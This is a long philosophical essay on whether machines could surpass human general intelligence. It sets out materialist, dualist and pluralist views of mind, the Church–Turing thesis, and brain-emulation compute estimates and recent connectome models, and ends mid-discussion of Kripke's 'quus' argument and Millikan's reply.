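# Could machines surpass human general intelligence? What materialist and pluralist views of mind imply

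## What would it mean for a machine to surpass human general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about whether a machine could have more of it than humans do, partly because they disagree about what minds and intelligence are. If minds are physical processes, there is no obvious obstacle to building one. But if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, it is less clear what "smarter than a human" could mean. A person can accept either idea without the other, and neither alone settles whether a machine could surpass human intelligence.

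### Turing's game and Good's machine

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the debate its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a test of performance. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

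Turing's imitation game tests how closely a machine resembles a person, so it is a poor measure of whether the machine surpasses one. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, he explained that a machine programmed to win would have to make such mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy in arithmetic would give it away. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He mentioned machines above the human level only briefly, replying to an argument from mathematical logic that some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but other machines might be cleverer still.

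The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition is very demanding, because a machine that far surpassed every chemist and every lawyer but wrote worse poetry than one poet would not meet it.

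Writers define "machine" differently. Turing allowed only digital computers in his game. An idealised computer with unlimited storage is now called a "Turing machine", and anything it could work out by a step-by-step procedure is called "computable". Later definitions are broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early account of superintelligence, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), allows for cultured brain tissue as well as computers. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that an artificial intelligence (AI) need not be a computational system. He counts even a person with non-biological brain implants as artificial, and keeps the human baseline fixed at present standards. Under these broader definitions, showing that no computer could equal the brain would not show that no machine could.

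### Views of mind and views of intelligence

Materialism, also known as physicalism, is the view that minds are physical processes or wholly depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but these features are patterns in the dots, so two pictures cannot differ in them unless their dots differ. Materialists think thoughts and feelings are related to the physical world in the same way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, materialism has been the dominant view since the mid-twentieth century, though it has always been challenged.

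Dualists reject materialism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* explains that substance dualism takes mind and body to be two distinct substances, one of them non-physical, and that most substance dualists think the two act on each other. On that view, a decision to raise a hand happens in a non-physical mind, which then moves the arm. Property dualism treats a human being as a wholly physical object, but one with some properties, such as the felt hurt of a burn, that are distinct from all its physical properties. If a non-physical mind steers behaviour, engineers may have no way to copy what it does, but they may still be able to copy the brain's performance if only the feeling is non-physical.

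Functionalism holds that what a state does makes it the kind of mental state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard example of pain, which is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and which tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity may play this role. If a silicon state in an android played it, the android would be in pain too. Most functionalists are materialists, but functionalism does not require materialism, since a non-physical state could in principle play the same role. Materialists do not have to be functionalists either. Some identify each type of mental state with a particular type of neural state, which seems to entail that a creature without a brain like ours cannot share our sensations or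 beliefs, however similar its behaviour. Materialism alone therefore does not imply that silicon could have a mind. The physicist Max Tegmark supplies the missing step in *Life 3.0*, where he writes that computation needs matter, but that any matter will do if it can form suitable building blocks, such as logic gates or connected neurons.

Pluralism about intelligence is the view that intelligence consists of many abilities that no single quantity captures. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) illustrate narrow ability with a chess program that cannot find its way to city hall and a self-driving car that cannot make a legal chess move. To compare the two, a pluralist will describe each system's ability profile, its level on each of many separate abilities, without reducing the profile to one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any such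 number would be arbitrary, since a system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about as plausible. They still speak of general intelligence, meaning success across many goals and environments, and treat it as a matter of degree in very many dimensions at once.

The rival single-scale view is that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Its best-known support is the g factor, which summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

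### Performance and understanding

Some critics think a machine could do everything a person does and still understand nothing. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either. He admitted that consciousness holds mysteries, but said his question could be answered without solving them.

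Chalmers takes a similar approach for a different reason. He stipulates, for his argument, that intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Bostrom's definition likewise leaves open whether a superintelligence has any experiences. Whether a system understands or is conscious is a separate question from what it can do. Below, "intelligence" refers only to performance, not to inner understanding or consciousness.

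Writers who focus on performance still disagree about how much to require. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with about the same breadth and level of ability as humans, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find no consensus on the term. They sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. OpenAI's definition, for instance, requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they included every computable environment in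 that range.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could be strong across such a vast range of environments. This is a fair objection to requiring strength in every environment. It is weaker if general intelligence is a matter of degree, because one system can succeed in more kinds of environment than another even if both fail in most.

### Three ways to surpass

In the weakest sense, to "surpass" humans is to be better at many tasks, which machines have been for a long time. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes observed that a clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than people can, and he accepted that machines might do many things as well as we do or better. But he expected them to fail at other things, and he thought those failures would show that they did not act from knowledge.

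Saying that a machine is better than humans at every human ability is a far stronger claim. A slightly weaker relation is dominance, where one mind is at least as good as another on every dimension considered and better on at least one. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets a stricter standard than dominance because it must be far better than humans at every intellectual activity.

"Surpass" can also mean scoring higher on an overall measure. This requires aggregation, which means combining levels on several dimensions into one ranking or score, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose a machine scores 90 in arithmetic, 90 in chess and 40 in reading emotions, while a person scores 50, 50 and 80. The machine is better at two of the three tasks but does not dominate. It wins on a plain average, 73 to 60. If reading emotions counts three times as much as each of the other tasks, the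 person wins, 68 to 60. If one mind dominated the other, it would come out ahead on any average that gives every ability positive weight.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence, all in the overall sense. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. Chalmers notes that AI+ and AI++ make sense only if intelligence can be compared between systems. He first assumes a single measure of intelligence, then drops that assumption later in the paper. AI+ requires only a ranking of systems, but AI++ also requires a way to compare the distances between them, such as the distance between a mouse and the most intelligent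 human.

Bostrom originally defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the most able people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. In his view, the scientific community does not qualify because it is not an intellect and does many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, gives the wording now in common use, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to what Good required but allows a few exceptions. It doesn't require an overall score, but someone still has to decide which domains are of interest.

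### Three ways to be possible

A machine is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and possible in engineering practice if people could build it with the knowledge, materials and time available to them. Anything engineers can build is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse does not hold in either case.

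Chalmers imagines a greater-than-human machine that takes two years to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. If every successor makes the same improvements, the generations take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which means that infinitely many fit into four years. This is logically possible, but physics as we know it forbids it. One reason, which Bostrom mentions in discussing the growth of computing power, is that a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Such limits give no reason to doubt that a machine could moderately surpass human intelligence, since human brains are probably nowhere near them.

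The gap between what physics allows and what engineers can build can be just as wide. A brain emulation simulates a brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its behaviour. The laws of nature may permit one although no laboratory can make it, so Chalmers's argument from emulation to human-level AI includes a separate premise about our future capacity to build one. His forecast also makes an exception for "defeaters", including disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

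Arguments against the possibility of superhuman machines involve different kinds of impossibility. Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables us to act, which in his time meant impossible for practical purposes. He thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action and could never hold enough of them. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument concerns physics and computation. According to Chalmers, Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, but one that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, digital computers cannot match us, though machines that exploit the same processes might. The pluralist doubt is closer to logic. If nothing makes one ability profile greater overall than another, then "higher overall intelligence" doesn't describe anything that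 could be built, although it would still be meaningful to call a machine better at every human ability.

### Where the positions fall

Some of the placements in the table below need qualification. Bostrom treats the brain as hardware whose workings a computer could imitate, but he doesn't state materialism outright, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel read him as placing intelligence on a single scale. Tegmark combines his view of computation with the view that no single number, such as an IQ, can capture intelligence. Descartes had no measured scale in mind, but he took reason to be one faculty, a "universal instrument". He argued that if animals' superior skill at some tasks were a sign of mind, they would have more reason than we do and would surpass us in everything.

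No one clearly holds the remaining combination, pluralism without materialism. Chalmers comes nearest, since he has sympathy for some forms of dualism about consciousness and reports pluralism without endorsing it. Accepting or rejecting materialism does not settle whether machines could surpass human intelligence. Chalmers and Descartes both depart from materialism but reach opposite conclusions about machines, while Penrose takes the brain to be physical and still denies that a computer could match it. Pluralism does not settle the question either, since Tegmark accepts it and expects no barrier to superhuman machines.

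| | Intelligence as one scale or faculty | Intelligence as many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| **Materialism** | Bostrom: superhuman machines are possible | Tegmark: superhuman machines are possible |
| **Denial of materialism** | Descartes: no machine can match human reason | No clear holder; Chalmers, the nearest, thinks superhuman machines probably possible |

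## If the mind is a physical process, could a machine match it?

A materialist who thinks a machine could match human intelligence needs to show more than that the brain is physical. A star is physical too, and nobody can build one. Chalmers fills in the missing steps with what he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
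3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries, barring the defeaters he allows for. Arguing that AI will go beyond the human level requires further premises.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. All the body's other organs appear to be machines, and he sees no reason to treat the brain differently. He supports the second premise by claiming that a simulation can follow physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as anyone likes, so one way to emulate a machine is to simulate all its smallest parts. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

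Critics have attacked all three premises. Awret (2012) reports in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on Chalmers's paper that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects the first two, arguing that the brain is non-computational. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen seems to reject them too because he thinks the brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answers that engineers could also simulate the body and its surroundings, or give the system a robot body. That would take more computing power, but the argument would still hold. Critics of the third premise mostly object that an emulation would lack understanding or consciousness, not that it would perform badly.

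### Other creatures, other materials

Materialists often defend the possibility of thinking machines by appealing to multiple realizability, the claim that the same kind of mental state can occur in different materials. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic case for it in 1967, arguing against the view that pain is one particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If it were, everything that feels pain would have to be capable of that exact state, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel it. Putnam thought it much more likely that these creatures share a functional organisation, a pattern of causes and effects that different brains can implement in different ways.

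Putnam's argument gives a reason to doubt that mammal tissue is essential to a mind, but it doesn't show that every material would work. Octopus and human neurons are both living cells that work by moving ions and releasing chemicals, and silicon differs from both far more than they differ from each other. We therefore need another reason to expect a computer to do what neurons do, and the usual one is the physical Church–Turing thesis.

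### From "physical" to "computable"

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward the original Church–Turing thesis in 1936. It holds that a Turing machine can compute every "effectively" computable function, meaning any function a person could work out by following fixed rules without insight. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did such work. Other logicians tried to capture the same idea with quite different definitions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, they were surprised to find that all the definitions picked out the same functions. This agreement is good evidence about what can be computed by following rules, but not about what physical systems such as stars or neurons can do.

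The physical thesis is a claim about nature, and the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of it in 1985. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir combine the two versions into the bold thesis, which is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. They contrast this with a modest thesis, which is that every function a physical system computes is Turing computable. The modest thesis covers only systems that compute, so it applies to a pocket calculator, but it applies to the planets only if they compute their own orbits.

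The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who introduced this distinction, defends only the modest version in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011). That version is not enough for the emulation argument, because it applies to the brain only if the brain's work is computation, which a critic such as Greenfield denies. The original thesis doesn't help either. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007), he examines the best-known arguments that use it to show that inner computations explain our mental capacities, and finds them unsound. To get from "the brain is physical" to "a computer could simulate it", a materialist needs the bold thesis, or at least the part of it that concerns brains.

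Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether the bold thesis is true. One possible counterexample is a pair of machines that might use relativity to solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The first machine runs the program and sends a signal if it stops. It does so in a region of spacetime where its endless running time fits inside an hour for the second machine, so if no signal arrives within that hour, the program never stops. The most realistic designs involve a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and physicists dispute whether the signal would destroy the receiver. Even if such a device is possible, the brain contains nothing like it.

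Brains may well contain random noise, and no Turing machine can compute the endless sequence of digits that a truly random physical source would produce if it ran forever. But the emulation argument requires only approximate behaviour, so an emulation does not have to reproduce the exact noise in a particular brain. With its own source of randomness, it could behave as that brain might have behaved.

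A third difficulty is mathematical. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation turns some computable starting conditions into uncomputable results. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such contrived starting conditions are unlikely to arise in nature, and that physics never gets beyond a few decimal digits of accuracy. These cases leave the bold thesis unproved, but they give little reason to think brains in particular violate it. Penrose's conjecture that mathematical insight depends on uncomputable processes in the brain would give such a reason, but it is highly controversial.

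Even if Penrose is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes, since, as Chalmers stresses, an AI need not be a computer. The conclusion could then still hold for machines, though not for computers. But the second premise would depend on our learning to control processes that nobody has yet identified, and progress in simulating neurons on computers would no longer be evidence for it.

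### From "computable" to "buildable"

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. Real computers have neither, so a brain could be computable in principle but take far too much time or memory to simulate. The technology writer Kevin Kelly bases an objection on this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He argues that all computers are equivalent if we ignore time and memory, but that time can be a matter of life and death in the real world, and two systems built on very different platforms will not be equivalent in real time. He infers that very human-like thought can only run on very human-like wet tissue. He adds that growing such tissue would be hugely expensive, and that the closer it came to a human brain, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead, which takes nine months.

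Kelly is right that two systems can be equivalent in principle without running at the same speed. But it doesn't follow that a machine must be made of materials similar to the brain's to match its speed. A modern laptop can run games written for a 1980s console by emulating the console's chips, and it can run them faster than the console did. Whether silicon could emulate a brain in real time depends on how much computation the emulation takes.

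A rough estimate can start from the mouse. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost of simulating one mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Their estimates cover simple models that treat a neuron as a single point and models that divide it into five compartments. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each costs as much as a mouse neuron, then:

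- 86 billion × 0.3 million ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
- 86 billion × 4 million ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second
- 86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory

The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, according to GeekWire, so in theory one existing machine is fast enough. Memory is a harder requirement to meet, because one of the best current AI chips, the Blackwell Ultra, holds at most 288 gigabytes. The emulation would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips, which would have to exchange signals fast enough to stay synchronized. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains, ahead of processing power. They also report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the human brain in scale, though with simplified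 neurons.

More detailed models need far more computing power. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the connections between neurons, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners. The model divides every neuron into a tree of many interacting compartments, and it took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025). A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons. Simulating one in real time at this level of detail would therefore take about 8,600 × 32, or 275,000, Fugakus, or about 10²³ operations per second. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the simulation used all of Fugaku at its top speed, which real programs rarely do.

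Published estimates for the human brain vary even more widely. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave a separate figure for each level of detail. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks without necessarily copying how the brain works.

| What the machine has to do | Operations per second |
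|---|---|
| Perform the brain's tasks by any method (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Simulate simple or five-compartment neurons (mouse figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up) | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Simulate a network of spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ |
| Simulate the electrical activity within neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² |
| Simulate neurons as the Fugaku model does (scaled up) | up to 10²³ |
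| Simulate the random behaviour of single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ |

The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about which details matter. Moving from neurons to compartments to molecules multiplies the number of quantities a simulation has to track and requires shorter time steps. If the connections and firing of neurons are enough, silicon computers are already fast enough. If single molecules matter, no foreseeable computer could simulate them fast enough, and Kelly may be right that only tissue can do what the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question. The highest estimates seem unlikely to be the relevant ones, since molecules in the brain constantly jostle at random and wear out while a person's abilities stay much the same.

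Even if human-like thought does require tissue, Kelly's objection does little to show that a machine could not match the human mind. Cultured brain tissue counts as a machine on the broader definitions, and the fact that babies are cheaper is a reason not to build one but does not make it impossible. Kelly himself expects silicon minds to exceed ours in many respects. He claims that they will think differently, but a machine can match human performance without thinking as humans do.

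### Worms, flies and mice

Nobody has yet emulated a brain of any size. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and call one that only matches the original's outputs a "simulation". A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style. If asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

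To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, known as a connectome, and recordings of its activity that show how the neurons behave. Both are incomplete even for the simplest animals. As of September 2025, no one had recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. The best recordings covered about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

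The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986 after some 15 years of work. Some computer models can now reproduce its zigzag crawl, and others can predict its neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Progress has been slow partly because the wiring doesn't determine the signals. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

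Work on fruit flies has drawn the most publicity. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly's brain is a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a real fly's connectome. The team chose a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and set by hand how the activity of those few steers the virtual body. Controllers already trained to imitate a real fly's gait then move the legs. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and its visual system has little effect on what the fly does.

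Neuroscientists objected when Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. About two weeks later, a University of Washington team responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They wired the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the motor neurons' output into leg movements. The model walked very much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. They note that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning took place in the network that drove the legs.

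The sphinx shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence of a successful emulation. It does not completely rebut Eon's fly, which uses a real fly's connectome and connects some of its neurons to behaviours they are known to influence. But Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead.

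Brain maps are improving quickly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it to play Doom* (2026). The map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly playing video games, but in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. He explains that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take or how each neuron responds to them.

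Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The wiring in the Fugaku model is an approximation built from databases of cell types and connections. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, but at $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

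None of this refutes Chalmers's second premise, because it allows centuries. In his later reply to critics, he guessed that we would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining details of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings. The fly and worm results suggest that he was right to allow time for those details. Besides emulation, Chalmers lists machine learning and artificial evolution as possible routes, and slow progress in copying brains is weak evidence of how far those can go.

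### What blind evolution shows

Chalmers's second argument relies on evolution rather than on copying the brain. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and that if evolution could do that, we can produce AI before long. Evolution has no foresight and started without intelligence, whereas engineers can plan ahead and study existing brains. He added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" so that anyone who suspects supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise openly.

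Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an entire planet to work with. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objects that if intelligence depended on the full complexity of that process, artificial evolution may be impossible within any relevant time. Chalmers replies that engineers' process needs to resemble evolution only in the respects that matter, and that they could take a very different route. He admits that he cannot prove such a route exists.

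In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a subtler problem called an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone asking how it arose would be living on a planet where it did. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore not by itself evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. If that success took extraordinary luck, engineers could fail to reproduce it.

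Shulman and Bostrom give two replies. The first appeals to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits. Octopuses evolved intelligence independently of us, and the selection effect cannot explain this, because we would be here to ask the question even if they had not. This evidence does not show how hard it was for nerve cells to evolve, because octopuses and humans probably inherited them from a common ancestor, but engineers can skip that step. A more serious limitation is that octopuses never reached the human level, so they are weak evidence about how hard it is to get from their level to ours.

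The second reply draws on a probability puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Many philosophers think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third, because tails produces twice as many wakings. The "self-indication assumption" applies similar reasoning to existence. Under this assumption, finding that you exist is a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist. Suppose that on one theory intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, and on another it evolves on one in a trillion. If everything else is equal, there would be a billion times as many observers on the first theory, so under the assumption your existence multiplies the odds in its favour by a billion.

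Awret reports that Shulman and Bostrom conclude from the two replies together that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly unlikely to evolve on an Earth-like planet. The second reply depends on the self-indication assumption, which many philosophers reject because it would let us settle questions in cosmology by reasoning alone, always preferring the theory that implies more inhabitants. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but he thinks the doubts about complexity and selection effects are serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, and he rests his case mainly on emulation.

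## Does an immaterial mind, or the need for real understanding, rule machines out?

The emulation argument assumes that physical parts alone produce intelligent behaviour. Some critics think something non-physical produces part of what people do, so a machine's performance must fall short. Others allow that a machine might match or outperform people at everything, but deny that performance is intelligence. Writers on AI often treat these two objections as one, but a machine that outperformed people at everything would disprove only the first.

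### A mind that moves the body

Descartes thought that a non-physical mind acts on the body, and he expected machines to fail at the tasks for which people need that mind. According to Madden's *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why*, Descartes took language to be the mark of the human mind. A machine might utter words, but he was certain that it could never find the right ones for the endless, quickly changing situations of ordinary conversation. This prediction concerns performance, so evidence can refute it. Language models now converse on almost any subject. People still disagree about whether these models have passed the Turing test (Rapaport 2026), but the models have come much closer than Descartes thought any machine could.

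The theory behind the prediction also faces an objection from 1643, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could push anything in the body. His answers never satisfied her. If a non-physical decision raises an arm, some neuron in the brain must fire when physical causes alone would not have made it fire. Neuroscientists have found no such neuron, but they are very far from tracing every cause in a living brain.

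Chalmers can therefore sympathise with dualism about consciousness and still expect human-level AI. To argue against human-level AI, a dualist has to claim that the non-physical mind changes what the brain does, and that engineers could neither imitate its effects nor create such a mind artificially. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, Chalmers sees little reason to think a machine could not imitate its effects, though he does not consider the question settled. If the brain relies on something nobody can emulate, engineers might still match human performance by other means, just as a pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic without copying their methods. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also doubted that computer programs could match people, but not because they believed in a non-physical mind.

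Turing considered a religious version of the claim, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. He rejected it, but also answered it in its own terms. He argued that an all-powerful God could give an elephant a soul, along with a brain good enough to serve it, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children, since both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing put little weight on any theological argument, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus.

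Catholics in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas would object to the word "mansions". The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, rejects the idea that the body is a shell around an inner core, and describes spirit and matter as forming a single nature. On this view, a soul could not simply be housed in a different body, so it is less clear what it would mean to give one to a machine.

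A machine that outperformed people at everything would refute the claim that such performance requires a non-physical mind, unless God had given that machine a soul. It would not refute dualism itself, because people might have non-physical minds even if a machine without one could do their jobs better.

### Thinking about every circle at once

Aquinas's followers usually argue more narrowly, from the intellect. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, treats pains, sensations of colour and mental images as bodily, and points out that other animals have sensations too. But he thinks no physical thing can grasp a concept. A circle on a blackboard has a particular size, and so does a mental picture of a circle, but the concept applies to every possible circle. Concepts are also more exact than pictures. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough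 to tell it from one with 1,002, yet we understand the difference. Feser thinks symbols in the brain would have the same shortcomings. Even if thinking about circles made neurons fire in a ring, the ring would be a particular one, and imperfect.

A materialist can reply that a symbol need not resemble what it stands for. The word "circle" is not round, yet it applies to all circles. Perhaps a symbol in the brain gets its meaning from the things that cause it. Feser answers that causes cannot separate meanings finely enough. Every figure with three angles also has three sides, so the same objects would cause the symbols for "three-angled" and "three-sided", though the two ideas differ. A materialist could still distinguish the symbols by their connections inside the brain, since one is linked to the idea of an angle and the other to the idea of a side.

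The philosopher Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, gave a sharper argument. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, reduces it to three lines, which amount to this:

1. Thinking in logic and mathematics has a determinate meaning.
2. Physical processes never have a determinate meaning.
3. Therefore, no such thinking is a physical process.

What something means is "determinate" if there is a fact about which of several possible meanings it has. To support the second premise, Ross borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Quus" is a function that gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. For example, 52 quus 3 is 55, but 68 quus 100 is 5. If a calculator has only handled numbers below 57, its outputs fit both functions. Testing it on larger numbers does not show which function it computes, because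 we can always redefine quus to differ from plus only at some point the calculator will never reach. Ross gives a version that differs only after 10⁴⁰ years, beyond the conjectured life of the universe.

Kripke used the example to raise a sceptical doubt about people, that there may be no fact about what anyone means by "plus". Ross concludes instead that the calculator never adds but only simulates adding. He argues that people really do add, so their thinking cannot be wholly physical. He thinks the reply that people also only simulate adding is self-defeating, because to deny that we add, we must already have a definite enough idea of addition to say what we cannot do.

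The best replies attack the second premise. A calculator is more than a list of its outputs. Its circuits add digit by digit and carry, and nothing in them would make the answer switch to 5 once the numbers got large enough. Kripke had anticipated this reply. He objected that real circuits wear out, and their physical state alone doesn't seem to settle whether a worn-out calculator is adding badly or computing some other function correctly. In 1990 the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed that natural selection provides a physical standard of error. Male hoverflies intercept females in mid-air by turning at an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Countless rules fit every flight their ancestors made, but Millikan argued that only one explains why those flights succeeded, so a fly that breaks that rule has made a mistake. Critics doubt that selection can pick out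 one rule from several that would have worked equally well.

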